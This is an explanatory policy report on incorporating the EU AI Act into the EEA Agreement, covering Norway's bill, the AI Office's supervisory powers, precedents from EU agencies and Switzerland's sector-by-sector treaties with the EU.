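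The AI Act's incorporation is already much later than the GDPR's was, since the Act's first bans took effect in the EU in February 2025. The amount to incorporate is also growing while the negotiations continue, and now includes the omnibus and the Commission's regulation on how it evaluates general-purpose models and fines their providers. Norway's ministry has judged that regulation EEA-relevant and acceptable, but will consider what changes the regulation needs only when the AI Act is incorporated. The ministry expects little effect in Norway, because the country has few if any companies that provide such models.

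### Parliament's approval under Article 103

Most Joint Committee decisions take effect without a vote in any parliament. Under Article 103, a state can declare that its constitution requires one. Norway's constitution requires parliament's consent to a treaty commitment that is especially important or that needs new legislation. The ministry decided that the AI Act qualifies, because it requires changes in Norwegian law and affects budgets and the organisation of public authorities. Such declarations are unusual. In the subcommittee on goods, three decisions had one in 2024, and nine in 2023.

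A decision with such a condition takes effect on the date it names if every state concerned has reported its parliament's approval by then. Otherwise it takes effect for all three states on the first day of the second month after the last report. If six months pass without approval, the decision applies provisionally, unless a state gives notice that it cannot accept this. If a state gives such notice, or a parliament rejects the decision, the consequences of refusal under Article 102 follow one month later, but never before the act applies in the EU.

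These deadlines are not always met. On 15 April 2026, 26 decisions were past the six-month limit and still awaiting a parliament's approval, up from 19 in October 2025.

A government can save most of this time by asking parliament early. In 2018 the Norwegian government put the GDPR statute and the consent to the Joint Committee decision to parliament in one proposal, before the committee had decided, so Norway had nothing left to approve when the decision came in July. The drawback is that parliament has to consent to a decision before seeing its final wording. That was acceptable for the GDPR because the government could describe the planned adaptations in detail. It is harder for the AI Act while the supervision of the largest models remains undecided.

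### Norway's bill

Norway started work on its national law before the AI Act had been taken into the EEA Agreement. The ministry sent the draft out for comment on 30 June 2025, with a deadline of 30 September, and received just under 150 replies. It planned to put a bill to parliament in spring 2026, as it told Datatilsynet in *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025* (2025). The law would then have taken effect in late summer, about when most of the AI Act was due to apply in the EU.

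No bill came that spring. By then the Commission had proposed the omnibus, and a bill based on the 2024 text would have given Norway rules that the EU was about to change. Tung told Estep in August 2026 that the government would first consult on the omnibus changes and hoped to put forward a bill in spring 2027. She said the timetable also depended on talks with the EU about adaptations and incorporation. Teige reported that her successor, Torgeir Micaelsen, opened that consultation on 30 October.

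If the bill arrives in spring 2027 and parliament passes it within a few months, the law could be in force before the EU's high-risk rules for hiring and credit begin on 2 December 2027. Norway would then have caught up on the part of the act that costs companies most, but it would have gone without most of the bans for more than two years and without the labelling duties for about a year. The schedule leaves little room for another delay, and it also depends on agreement with the EU, which Norway does not control.

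The government could pass the law first and have it take effect later. Norway did this with the GDPR, when parliament passed the statute a few weeks before the Joint Committee's decision. The bill would still have to describe the adaptations, because it must name who supervises what.

### Iceland and Liechtenstein

The act is also missing from the agreement for Iceland and Liechtenstein, because one Joint Committee decision incorporates it for them and Norway together. Until that decision is made, each could only copy the text into national law on its own.

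In Iceland, as in Norway, an EU regulation has no effect until a national statute or ministerial regulation gives it force. In Liechtenstein, a regulation applies directly as soon as the decision incorporating it is in force, and the country only has to add national rules on matters such as authorities and fines.

Past records suggest that Iceland is more likely than Norway to be late with this part. The EFTA Surveillance Authority publishes the share of EU single-market directives that each state has failed to turn into national law on time. In November 2024 it was 2.1% for Iceland, 1.2% for Norway and 0.6% for Liechtenstein, and all three were slower than a year earlier. The authority's benchmark is 1%, and it is moving towards 0.5%. These figures are an imperfect guide, because they count directives and the AI Act is a regulation. But Iceland has to write national rules in either case,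 with a much smaller civil service than Norway's.

A state's size also affects how easily it can meet the act's other requirements. Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 inhabitants, would need independent authorities, at least one to approve testing bodies and at least one to supervise the market. It would also need a regulatory sandbox, though states may set one up jointly. Liechtenstein is also in a customs union with Switzerland and lets goods that meet either Swiss or EEA rules circulate on its territory. Once the AI Act applies there, shops could legally sell machines with AI built to Swiss rules alongside those built to EU rules, and the authorities would have to make sure that the former did not go on to Austria as if they complied with EU rules.

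### The right to refuse

The EEA Agreement requires consensus to take in an EU act, so a state can refuse one, and Article 102 sets out what happens if it does. Norwegian politicians call this ability to refuse a "right of reservation", though the agreement does not use that phrase.

If the three states decide not to take over the AI Act, the Joint Committee must first try to find a solution acceptable to both sides. If that fails, it examines other ways of keeping the agreement working, and may, for example, recognise that existing national law is equivalent to the EU act. It has six months from the day the matter came before it, or until the act enters into force in the EU if that is later. If the committee still has no decision by then, the part of the agreement that the new act affects counts as provisionally suspended, unless the committee decides otherwise. The suspension begins after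 another six months, but not before the act applies in the EU. People and companies keep the rights they have already acquired, and the two sides must go on looking for a solution that would end the suspension.

The committee itself has to identify the "affected part" of the agreement. This is easy for most acts, because a new act usually replaces or amends an old one on the same subject. The AI Act replaces no earlier law on AI. It amends EU laws on cars, tractors, aircraft, ship equipment, railways and consumers' collective lawsuits, but suspending the common rules for cars because of a dispute over AI would hurt EU exporters as well. The EU would have trouble finding a part that was clearly connected to the dispute and whose suspension would hurt only the other side. But if the AI Act were already in the agreement and a state refused an amendment to it, the affected part would presumably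 be the act itself, and that state's AI companies would again be outsiders in the EU market.

In practice, states postpone EU acts and rarely refuse them openly. The Joint Committee's May 2026 report lists the files on which discussions have not concluded. They include a 2014 directive on protecting bank deposits and, among the oldest, a 2003 regulation on genetically modified food and feed. A government that dislikes an EU rule can apparently delay it for two decades without losing any part of the agreement. The AI Act is not on the list, which suggests that it is late but not in dispute.

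Norway has more at stake than the formal penalty. Two thirds of its exports go to the EU, and the foreign minister counts over 400,000 jobs that depend on the EEA Agreement. According to his work programme, Norway also wants to join many EU initiatives that the agreement does not cover, and it depends on the member states' goodwill to do so. He named reducing the backlog of EU acts as one way of earning that goodwill. An open refusal would lose Norway some of it, even if the EU suspended nothing.

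### The postal directive

Norway came closest to testing the right with the EU's third postal directive. The directive, adopted in 2008, required member states to open the last protected part of their postal markets to competition, in most cases letters under 50 grams. Most had until the end of 2010. Norway's state-owned Posten still had a monopoly on those letters, and the profits helped pay for delivery in a long, thinly populated country. Postal workers and rural politicians feared that competitors would take the cities and leave Posten with the expensive routes.

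In April 2011 the congress of the governing Labour Party voted to reject the directive. That May, Labour's coalition government with the Socialist Left and the Centre Party told the EU at an EEA Council meeting that it did not want the directive in the agreement. This was the first time an EEA EFTA state had refused an EU act outright. The EU objected and pressed Norway to reconsider.

The affected part would have been the earlier postal directives, so any suspension could have been narrow. It could still have hurt a Norwegian company, since Posten competed for letters in Sweden's already open market through its subsidiary CityMail. But the EU suspended nothing, and talks went on for more than two years, until a new centre-right government took office in October 2013 and dropped the objection. Norway ended the monopoly on 1 January 2016.

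Norway could therefore refuse a directive for over two years without visible consequences, which is some evidence that its right to refuse is real. But the dispute ended with a Norwegian election, so nobody learned what the EU would have done if Norway had held out. The stakes for the EU were also low. Foreign companies lost the chance to deliver light letters in a market of five million people, and little else in the single market depended on it. Refusing the AI Act would matter more to the EU, because products with AI cross borders constantly and EU governments would soon ask why a competitor across the border should sell under lighter rules.

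The dispute also shows that refusing an EU act is easier to reverse than accepting one. One government's refusal ended when the next government announced that it had changed the policy. A state cannot reverse an acceptance in the same way, because removing an act from the agreement requires the EU's consent.

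## Supervising general-purpose AI where EU bodies have no authority

Most of the AI Act would fit easily into the EEA Agreement, because national authorities enforce it and Norway can appoint one just as Sweden can. The provisions that let the Commission give orders to companies would be harder to fit.

When Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein joined the single market, they did not let EU institutions give orders on their territory, except in competition law. The EEA therefore has a two-pillar structure, in which the Commission and the Court of Justice supervise the EU states while the EFTA Surveillance Authority and the EFTA Court supervise the other three. This suited the EU law of the time, which mostly put duties on governments. If Iceland failed to carry out a directive, the Surveillance Authority could take it to the EFTA Court, just as the Commission could take France to the Court of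 Justice. Since about 2010, however, the EU has let central bodies decide more and more cases about individual companies, and each time the EEA has needed a substitute for the EU body in the three non-EU states.

In a December 2024 memo on europalov.no, Norway's digitalisation ministry concluded that the Joint Committee would have to write adaptation texts for Articles 88 to 93 of the AI Act, on general-purpose models, and for Article 75, on AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The omnibus has since widened Article 75, so the Committee now has more to adapt.

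### The AI Office's powers over models

The AI Office can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, request changes and fine the provider. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). When the Commission evaluates a model, it can require access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the computers that run it. Its evaluators can inspect and alter the system's state while using it, and can have as much access as the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off its logging, so that the provider cannot see what the evaluators tried.

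If the results are bad, the Commission can request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model under Article 93 of the act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). A provider that ignores the request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any promises from that dialogue binding.

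Before it fines a company, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages. The answer must be in an official EU language, so it cannot be in Norwegian or Icelandic. In urgent cases, where the company appears to be breaking the act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These may include keeping the model off the market.

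### The AI Office's powers over chatbots and platforms

The EU rewrote Article 75 in the omnibus, and the new version has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. It puts the best-known chatbots and AI inside the largest online platforms under the AI Office. Most businesses that use these systems remain under national supervision.

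Besides carrying out inspections and imposing fines, the AI Office can order a company to explain its system, preserve data and pay a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day that it refuses to comply. The European Commission pays the proceeds into the EU budget, and only the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine.

National authorities have a smaller role. An authority that suspects a chatbot of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office must reply within four months. The AI Office must notify the national authority before it takes a system off that country's market. Providers report serious incidents with high-risk systems of this kind to the AI Office. It then passes the information to the country where the provider or its representative is based, which would be Ireland for many American companies.

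If Norway copied Article 75 into its own law without an agreement on who would use the powers it grants, neither Nkom, the Norwegian communications authority, nor the AI Office could act against a foreign chatbot. The text reserves that power to the AI Office, which has no authority in Norway. Norwegians would have the same rights on paper as Swedes, but nobody could enforce them against the companies whose AI they use most.

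### How the EEA has dealt with EU agencies before

After the financial crisis the EU set up three agencies to supervise banking, insurance and securities markets, and they began work in 2011. In some situations they can give binding orders to national authorities and to individual firms. The EEA EFTA states could not accept that, and the regulations establishing the agencies stayed outside the EEA Agreement for years. In October 2014 finance ministers from both sides agreed in principle on a compromise, under which the relevant EU agency drafts a decision and the EFTA Surveillance Authority formally adopts it. The Joint Committee incorporated the regulations on that basis in September 2016.

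Later decisions reuse the formula. One example is the Council of the European Union's *Draft Decision of the EEA Joint Committee amending Annex IX* (2025), which concerns European Green Bonds and the firms that check them. The Surveillance Authority's decisions are to be, "without undue delay", "adopted on the basis of drafts prepared by ESMA", the EU's securities agency. If such a firm in Oslo came under suspicion, the case would go as follows:

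1. The Surveillance Authority consults ESMA and appoints an independent investigating officer.
2. If the Authority inspects the firm's offices, ESMA's officials have the right to take part.
3. ESMA lets the firm comment on its findings, then drafts the decision.
4. The Authority adopts the decision and any fine, using only findings on which the firm could comment.
5. The firm can appeal to the EFTA Court, but the decision stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it.

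The draft's limits on the Norwegian judge who has to authorise the inspection are worded almost the same as the omnibus's limits for inspections by the AI Office. The negotiators could therefore take much of the wording they need from the financial decisions.

Norwegian officials now treat the arrangement as routine. The Norwegian government (2026) described an equivalent change for administrators of financial benchmarks as following from the two-pillar system. But incorporation can take years. In 2026 the Council of the EU was still handling a draft decision, with the same kind of clause, to incorporate a financial supervision regulation from December 2019.

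The crypto-assets regulation, MiCA, shows how complicated the formula can become. The EU adopted MiCA in May 2023, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) followed in December 2024. Its draft contains 63 lettered adaptations, many of which only insert the Surveillance Authority's name beside an EU body's. MiCA puts the largest crypto tokens under the European Banking Authority (EBA). For tokens issued from Oslo or Vaduz, according to the Council of the European Union's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the Surveillance Authority concludes that a token meets the criteria, and the EBA then writes a draft decision. The issuer and the authorities have 20 working days to comment. The EBA considers the comments and prepares the text that the Surveillance Authority adopts.

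MiCA also has a faster procedure, which would matter for AI. If urgent action is needed to prevent "significant and imminent damage" to financial stability or to the holders of the tokens, the Surveillance Authority can adopt an interim decision, which the EBA still drafts, before hearing the company.

In energy, decisions pass through one more body before they reach companies. The EU's energy agency, ACER, can settle disputes between national regulators, for example over a cable between two countries. Under the Joint Committee's decision of May 2017, ACER drafts a decision on the dispute, and the Surveillance Authority adopts it and sends it to the Norwegian energy regulator, which has to be independent of the government. The regulator then instructs the grid company. Norway's parliament approved the arrangement in March 2018 after one of the fiercest debates on the EEA in years, and it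 took effect only in October 2019, when Iceland had approved it too.

Regulation 2021/1232, the temporary rules on detecting child sexual abuse material in private messages, needed far less adaptation. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Decision of the EEA Joint Committee amending Annex XI* (2025) gives the EFTA Surveillance Authority little to do beyond receiving providers' reports. That is enough because the regulation gives the Commission no power to issue orders to providers. The same arrangement would work for the AI Act's reporting duties, such as the notice a company must give when its model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, but it provides no way to issue orders or fines.

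Two older arrangements do not involve the Surveillance Authority. For medicines that the Commission approves centrally, the EEA EFTA states take corresponding national decisions within 30 days, so a Norwegian agency issues the Norwegian approval. For large mergers, the EEA Agreement gives the Commission sole competence, and its decisions apply directly in Norway.

### Whose companies?

Copying the financial formula into the AI Act would leave a gap. The drafts on green bonds and crypto-assets give the EFTA Surveillance Authority power over firms established in an EFTA state and leave the rest to the EU agency. The companies that make the largest AI models are American and Chinese, with a few in the EU. The Surveillance Authority would therefore supervise almost none of them, and the Commission would supervise the rest.

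EU bodies' lack of authority in Norway causes little trouble in finance, where firms usually need a registration or licence. If ESMA withdraws a French firm's registration, the firm also loses the basis for offering its services in Norway. By contrast, a company needs no licence to sell a general-purpose AI model and may do so until it is ordered to stop, so an order to withdraw a model must itself be valid in Norway.

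The alternative is to divide the work by market, so that the Surveillance Authority decides about any model on sale in the three states, wherever its provider is based. That closes the gap but could punish a company twice for the same conduct. Fines under the AI Act depend on worldwide turnover, so the Commission and the Surveillance Authority could each base a fine on the same global sum. Two courts would also review the same facts. If the Court of Justice upheld a withdrawal and the EFTA Court annulled the matching decision for Norway, the model would be legal in Norway but not in Sweden.

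The negotiators could avoid most of this by treating withdrawals separately from fines and inspections. Withdrawals should apply wherever the model is on sale, because they concern a market, while fines and inspections concern a company and can follow its place of establishment, as in finance. The Surveillance Authority would then inspect and fine the few providers based in the three states, and the Commission would fine all others, so no provider would be fined by both.

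### What the Norwegian constitution allows

Norway's parliament must consent before an international body can make decisions that directly bind people and companies in the country, and the constitution gives it two ways to do so. Under section 26, an ordinary majority is enough if the transfer of power is only slightly intrusive. Under section 115, parliament can transfer more power, but only within a limited field and to an international organisation that Norway belongs to or is joining. A section 115 vote requires at least two thirds of the members to be present and three quarters of those voting to agree.

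In an opinion of 26 March 2021, the Supreme Court explained when an ordinary majority is enough. Parliament had asked for the opinion, a right it rarely uses, on the EU's fourth railway package, under which the EU's railway agency would issue safety certificates and vehicle approvals valid in Norway. The court accepted an ordinary majority after considering, among other things, how extensive and how clearly limited the powers were, and what social and political interests they affected. In 2023 it applied the same test to ACER, in a case brought by the campaign group Nei til EU, and again found that an ordinary majority had been enough.

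The AI Office's powers over models might pass that test, because they concern a narrow technical subject and a handful of companies, hardly any of them Norwegian. But they go further than ACER's in one respect, because they bind private companies, which face large fines if they disobey, rather than a regulator. The new Article 75 makes the test harder to pass. It adds inspections of business premises, whose necessity no Norwegian judge may question, and it covers chatbots and social media that a large part of the population uses. Deciding whether such a service may stay open affects what people can read and say, which is politically more sensitive than approving railway carriages.

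Parliament took the cautious route in 2016, when it accepted the financial arrangement under section 115 even though the Surveillance Authority was to adopt the decisions. A government that relied on an ordinary majority for the AI Act could face a lawsuit like Nei til EU's and several years of doubt about every decision. The three-quarters majority that section 115 requires looks attainable. If all 169 members vote, 43 can block the consent, and the three parties that have most consistently opposed such transfers, the Centre Party, the Socialist Left and Red, won 27 seats between them in 2025.

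Norway's parliament can let an EU body exercise minor powers directly, as it did with the railway agency. Powers that are more than minor have to go to an organisation that Norway belongs to, which points to the Surveillance Authority. This requirement has the odd result that the more intrusive the AI Office's powers are, the stronger the case for having a small EFTA body sign decisions that it could hardly have prepared itself. The merger rules weaken this reading somewhat, since parliament accepted the Commission's power over mergers in 1992 as part of the whole EEA Agreement, by the three-quarters majority. But it would be risky for a government to rely on that alone.

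### A model withdrawn, seen from Oslo

Suppose that the AI Act is in the EEA Agreement, and that an American company sells a model across Europe through a representative in Dublin. The AI Office evaluates the model and finds that it helps untrained users attack hospital networks. The Commission judges the matter urgent and orders the company to take the model off the market. The order binds the company at once in Ireland and Sweden, but its effect in Norway depends on which precedent the EEA Joint Committee followed when it added the Act to the Agreement.

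If the committee used the financial formula with its usual scope, no authority could bind the company in Norway, because the company has no seat in an EFTA state. If the formula covered every model on sale, the AI Office would send a draft decision to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, whose board has three members, one from each state. The board could adopt it within days under an urgency clause like MiCA's, but without one it would probably have to let the company comment first. A comment period of 20 working days, as in MiCA, would take four weeks, plus drafting time. The AI Office could save most of that time by hearing the company once for both its own decision and the Authority's.

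Under the ACER model, the Surveillance Authority would address its decision to Nkom, and Nkom would order the company to withdraw the AI model. Norwegian administrative law normally requires advance notice to the company, which could add several weeks. Under the medicines model, Nkom would issue a decision matching the Commission's within 30 days, without going through the Surveillance Authority.

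The table gives the results. Only the 30 days for medicines are a fixed limit, and the other periods are estimates.

| Precedent | Who binds the company in Oslo | Delay after the EU's order |
|---|---|---|
| Financial services, companies based in the three states only | Nobody | No order |
| Financial services, extended to every model on sale | EFTA Surveillance Authority, on the AI Office's draft | Days if urgent, otherwise one to two months |
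| ACER | Nkom, after a decision by the EFTA Surveillance Authority | Two to three months |
| Regulation 2021/1232 | Nobody | No order |
| Medicines | Nkom, matching the Commission's decision | Up to 30 days |
| Mergers | The Commission | None |

The delay can matter because a company that has to leave the EU market might stay in Norway. Such a company will often leave Norway too, since a separate service for five and a half million people is seldom worth maintaining. But switching a service on or off by country is easy. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in spring 2023, OpenAI blocked it in Italy for about four weeks and kept it running in the rest of Europe. A company that thinks the Commission is wrong and is fighting its order in court has a reason to stay open wherever the order does not apply.

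The medicines model seems the best fit for withdrawals. It sets a deadline, which the financial formula lacks, and the order comes from an authority that already supervises the Norwegian market. Thirty days is too long for an urgent case, but the Joint Committee could set a shorter limit for interim measures. Nkom would have no real choice, however, so calling the decision Norwegian would be partly a fiction. The same is largely true of the Surveillance Authority, which would adopt a draft decision on an AI model whose weights it had never examined. Parliament would still have to decide whether an obligation to copy the Commission's orders transfers power, and the three-quarters majority would again be the safe course.

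### A country with few model makers

In a memo published by Europalov, the ministry wrote that Norway has few or no providers of general-purpose models, which is a fair description. Norwegian universities and the National Library have released language models, but they made most of them by training foreign models further on Norwegian text, which often does not create a new model under the act.

The remark is relevant to the memo's subject, the burden that the regulation will place on people and organisations in Norway. It also helps the government with parliament, since a power that would rarely affect a Norwegian company is easier to describe as slightly intrusive. But it barely covers what happens if the supervision is missing. Norwegians use foreign models every day, and a country without model makers depends more than others on foreign supervisors because it has no domestic company to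 inspect.

Norwegian companies also build products on other companies' AI models. The AI Act lets such companies complain to the AI Office if the model provider breaks the rules, for example by withholding required documentation. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint, it must hear the company that complained before closing them without a fine. A recruitment software company in Bergen needs the right to complain as much as one in Gothenburg does. Nkom likewise needs the right to ask the AI Office to investigate a chatbot and to get an answer within four months. Neither right gives anyone in Brussels power over Norway. The Joint Committee could grant both by reading "Member States" and "market surveillance authorities" to include the three states, as the MiCA draft does for financial supervisors, even if the argument over withdrawals and fines takes years to settle.

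## How Switzerland takes over EU rules sector by sector

Switzerland takes over only some EU rules, and Swiss authorities apply nearly all of them. It has therefore largely avoided the question of which foreign body may give orders to companies on its territory. The weakness is that its treaties with the EU go out of date. If the EU changes its rules and will not agree to update a treaty, Swiss companies lose market access that the treaty still grants them, as makers of medical devices did in 2021. A package of new treaties, now before the Swiss parliament, would oblige both sides to keep the old ones current.

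### Treaties by subject, and voluntary copying

According to the Swiss Federal Council's factsheet *Institutional elements* (2026), five of the seven agreements of 1999, all but those on public procurement and research, give Switzerland access to parts of the single market. A joint committee runs each of the five and can act only when both sides agree, so neither side has to add a new EU law, such as one on lifts, to a treaty.

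Switzerland follows a good deal of EU law anyway. Since 1988 the government has compared its bills with EU law and told parliament where they differ. Since 2010 it has also let in many goods that are legally on sale in the EU, even where Swiss rules differ. The EU gives nothing in return for either practice.

A country that copies EU rules can occasionally gain EU recognition without a treaty. In September 2023 Switzerland brought in a new data protection law close to the GDPR. The following January the Commission confirmed that Swiss law protects personal data adequately, so companies in the EU can keep sending data there without extra safeguards. But the Commission takes that decision alone and can withdraw it. The AI Act has no comparable procedure for a country that copies it.

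### One test for two markets

The mutual recognition agreement has been in force since June 2002. It covers 20 product sectors, including machinery, lifts and medical devices, which make up 76% of Swiss industrial exports to the EU, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026).

The *Agreement between the European Community and the Swiss Confederation on mutual recognition* (2002), published in the Official Journal, gives each sector its own chapter in an annex. Each chapter lists the Swiss and EU laws on the product, the authorities that approve testing bodies, and any special rules. Where the agreement's committee decides that the two sets of laws are equivalent, a manufacturer needs only one test, in Switzerland or the EU, to sell in both.

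Recognition is less useful without a finding of equivalence. A Swiss laboratory can still test a product against the EU's requirements, and the EU must accept the result, but a manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets has to satisfy two sets of rules. This is the case for some requirements for pre-packed goods such as bottles.

Switzerland and the EU each vouch for the competence of their own testing bodies. The other side has 60 days to object to a new body, and can later challenge a body's competence in exceptional cases. After such a challenge, the two sides examine the body together, and the authority that approved it must normally suspend it until they agree.

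The agreement also removes the need for an importer or authorised representative in the EU, a requirement that a software company like Talvik cannot avoid. The Swiss government gives the example of a medium-sized manufacturer of machine tools that exports mainly to Italy and Germany. Its American competitor must have an importer or representative in the EU and put that firm's contact details on every machine. The Swiss manufacturer needs neither, because EU authorities can ask the Swiss authorities or the company itself for documents.

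All of this depends on the chapter listing the laws currently in force. Each side must tell the other about new rules at least 60 days before they take effect. The committee then considers what they mean for the agreement and amends the chapter. In a routine decision, the EU–Switzerland mutual recognition committee (2017) updated the annex after the EU had adopted new directives on pressure vessels and pressure equipment and Switzerland had changed its own rules to match.

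But the committee acts only by mutual agreement, and the treaty sets no deadline for an update. A party that thinks the other is unfairly blocking an update can complain only to the same committee. The EU can therefore end a chapter's benefits without terminating anything, by replacing the law the chapter refers to and declining to discuss the new one.

### Medical devices after May 2021

The EU adopted a stricter regulation on medical devices in 2017, partly in response to a scandal over French breast implants filled with industrial silicone. It required better clinical evidence and closer monitoring of devices after sale. It began to apply on 26 May 2021, after a year's delay during the pandemic. Switzerland had rewritten its own rules to match, so the committee could have found the new laws equivalent, as it had the old ones.

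The EU refused to update the chapter because it would not go on updating the old treaties without a framework agreement obliging Switzerland to keep up with EU law across the single-market treaties. The two sides had been negotiating that agreement for several years, but the Swiss government broke off the talks on the day the regulation began to apply.

From then on, Swiss manufacturers had the same obligations as any other supplier from outside the EU, as Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026) describes. A company in Bern that makes hip implants had to find a representative in the EU, change its labels, and get its certificates from a testing body in the EU, even though its implants and the substance of the rules they had to meet had not changed.

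In 2021 the Swiss industry estimated that the change would cost about CHF 114 million at the start and CHF 75 million a year afterwards, or between 1% and 2% of its annual sales to the EU. These were forecasts, made while its trade association was campaigning for an update, but they are plausible because a representative and a new label are modest expenses for a large company. Small manufacturers with many different products suffer more, since the work grows with the number of products rather than with sales.

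Trade continued. The MedDeviceGuide's *EU Switzerland MRA Update 2026* (2026), a guide for manufacturers, reports that the EU takes about 46% of Swiss device exports, while only about 10% of the EU's device imports come from Switzerland. The EU could therefore wait much longer than Switzerland could.

Patients were affected too, because Swiss authorities lost their place in the EU's joint monitoring of devices. The Swiss government says this makes it harder for them to get the information they need to act quickly on unsafe products. For example, they may hear later than EU authorities about a faulty pacemaker sold in both markets.

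In response, Switzerland now requires manufacturers in the EU to have a representative in Switzerland and to register with Swissmedic, the Swiss agency for medicines and medical devices. The government phased in the representative requirement by the summer of 2022. It continued to accept certificates from the EU's testing bodies and did not require a second round of tests.

This restrained reply still made imports more expensive. Switzerland buys 54% of its imported devices from the EU, and a manufacturer of a specialised surgical instrument may decide that a market of nine million people is too small to justify appointing a representative. In November 2022 the Swiss parliament told the government to also allow devices approved outside Europe, such as those that American regulators have cleared.

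A small country can match EU rules exactly, on time and at its own expense, and still lose EU recognition for reasons unrelated to the product. The risk would be greater for AI because the rules change more often. The EU adopted its medical devices regulation nearly 25 years after the main directive it replaced, but it amended the AI Act within two years. Each time the rules changed, the present agreement would have to be updated with the EU's consent.

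Swiss machinery manufacturers could be the next to lose their advantage over American competitors. A new EU machinery regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the old directive in January 2027, and the advantage will end unless Switzerland and the EU update the machinery chapter of their mutual recognition agreement.

### The duty to keep up

The two sides began again and in December 2024 concluded a new set of treaties, which the Swiss call Bilaterals III. The framework agreement would have put one set of institutional rules above all the single-market treaties, whereas the new package adds similar rules to each treaty, with exceptions to suit its subject. The rules for product testing are in the Council of the European Union's *Institutional Protocol to the Agreement* (2026).

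Switzerland and the EU must update the agreement to include new EU acts in its field "as quickly as possible after their adoption". The committee still decides by consensus, and a decision cannot take effect before the act applies in the EU. In product testing, Switzerland must have law that achieves the same result as the EU act, but it does not have to apply the act itself. In other fields, Swiss courts and authorities can apply a sufficiently precise EU rule directly, much as in Liechtenstein.

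Switzerland's duty to take over EU rules covers only the subjects of the treaties, with some exceptions. Switzerland keeps its special rules for bottles and does not have to accept EU changes that would weaken its wage protection. *Fact Check Bilaterals III* (2026), by economiesuisse, the main Swiss business federation, points out that the duty does not cover the existing agreement on farm products or the 1972 free trade agreement.

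It would be hard to decide whether the agreement covers the AI Act, because the agreement has a chapter on lifts but none on hiring software. Switzerland could argue that the whole act falls outside the agreement's scope, while the EU could argue that the parts that apply to lifts fall within it. The committee can add a chapter, but only by consensus, and Switzerland's own plans for AI law do not involve copying the act.

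Switzerland has far more time than the EEA EFTA states to approve a committee decision at home. It has up to two years from the day it tells the EU that the decision needs approval, and a third year if opponents launch a referendum. In the meantime, Switzerland and the EU apply the decision provisionally, unless Switzerland gives reasons why it cannot. The EEA Agreement allows six months for approval.

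The extra time lets parliaments and voters consider new duties, but it can hurt companies when the EU eases its rules. Suppose the AI Act's rules for lifts had been in the agreement when the omnibus postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028. If Switzerland had needed a referendum to accept the postponement and been unable to apply it provisionally, its lift makers could have come under the high-risk rules a year before their competitors in the EU.

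Under the package, each side monitors the agreement on its own territory, and the Commission has no general power to supervise Swiss companies. An EU body can investigate or issue decisions in Switzerland only if the agreement specifically gives it that power. The AI Office's orders to withdraw a model would have no effect in Switzerland without such a clause, and Switzerland has no equivalent of the EFTA Surveillance Authority to adopt them instead.

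### What happens if Switzerland says no

Like the EEA EFTA states, Switzerland could refuse a new EU act. Suppose that voters reject a rule on lifts that falls within the agreement. The dispute would then go through these steps:

1. The committee looks for a solution for three months.
2. If it finds none, either side can take the dispute to an arbitral tribunal, with equal numbers of Swiss and EU arbitrators and a chair whom they appoint jointly.
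3. If the tribunal needs an interpretation of EU law to decide the case, it must ask the EU's Court of Justice, and the answer binds it.
4. If the tribunal finds that Switzerland has broken the agreement, Switzerland has a reasonable period to comply.
5. If it does not, the EU can announce proportionate compensatory measures, which take effect three months later at the earliest.
6. Switzerland can ask the tribunal to review whether the measures are proportionate, and to suspend them until it has decided.

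Switzerland can stop at any point in this process and accept the EU's measures. A rejected act does not become part of the treaty, and nobody can enforce it in a Swiss court, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Legal aspects of the Switzerland–EU package (Bilaterals III)* (2026). The same rules bind the EU. If the EU refused to update a chapter, as it did for medical devices, Switzerland could take the dispute to the tribunal and, if the EU ignored the ruling, respond with measures of its own.

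The Swiss government illustrates compensatory measures with a hypothetical dispute over Switzerland letting helicopter pilots fly until 65, when the EU's limit is 60. A tribunal rules against Switzerland, but Switzerland keeps its age limit. The EU could then stop recognising Swiss helicopter licences, but it could not exclude Swiss universities from research programmes, because compensatory measures must stay within the single-market agreements. This restriction matters to the Swiss because they lost full access to the EU's research programme in 2021, after the framework talks failed.

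The measures can still affect people who had no part in the dispute. The EU may take them under any of the single-market agreements except the one on farm products, so it could respond to a dispute over lifts with measures on road transport. Nobody knows yet how a tribunal would judge whether such a response was proportionate. A government that refused an EU rule on lifts would then have to explain to hauliers why they were affected.

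The EU did not want Switzerland to pick only the agreements it liked, so the seven agreements of 1999 are tied together. If either side ends one of them, all seven lapse six months later. The new protocols leave this clause unchanged. In September 2020, almost 62% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end the free movement of people, which would also have put the agreements on product testing, transport and aviation at risk. Switzerland could therefore refuse a single EU rule with limited consequences, but it could not leave one of these agreements without losing the rest.

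### Who has the last word on EU law

Opponents of the package object to "foreign judges", a phrase that recalls the Federal Charter of 1291, one of the country's founding documents, in which three valleys vowed to accept no judge from outside. economiesuisse replies that the agreements provide for no such judges. Swiss courts would still decide cases in Switzerland and German courts cases in Germany, and only disputes between the two governments would go to the tribunal. The Swiss government adds that the Court of Justice "never rules on a dispute" and that the tribunal decides whether it needs to consult the court.

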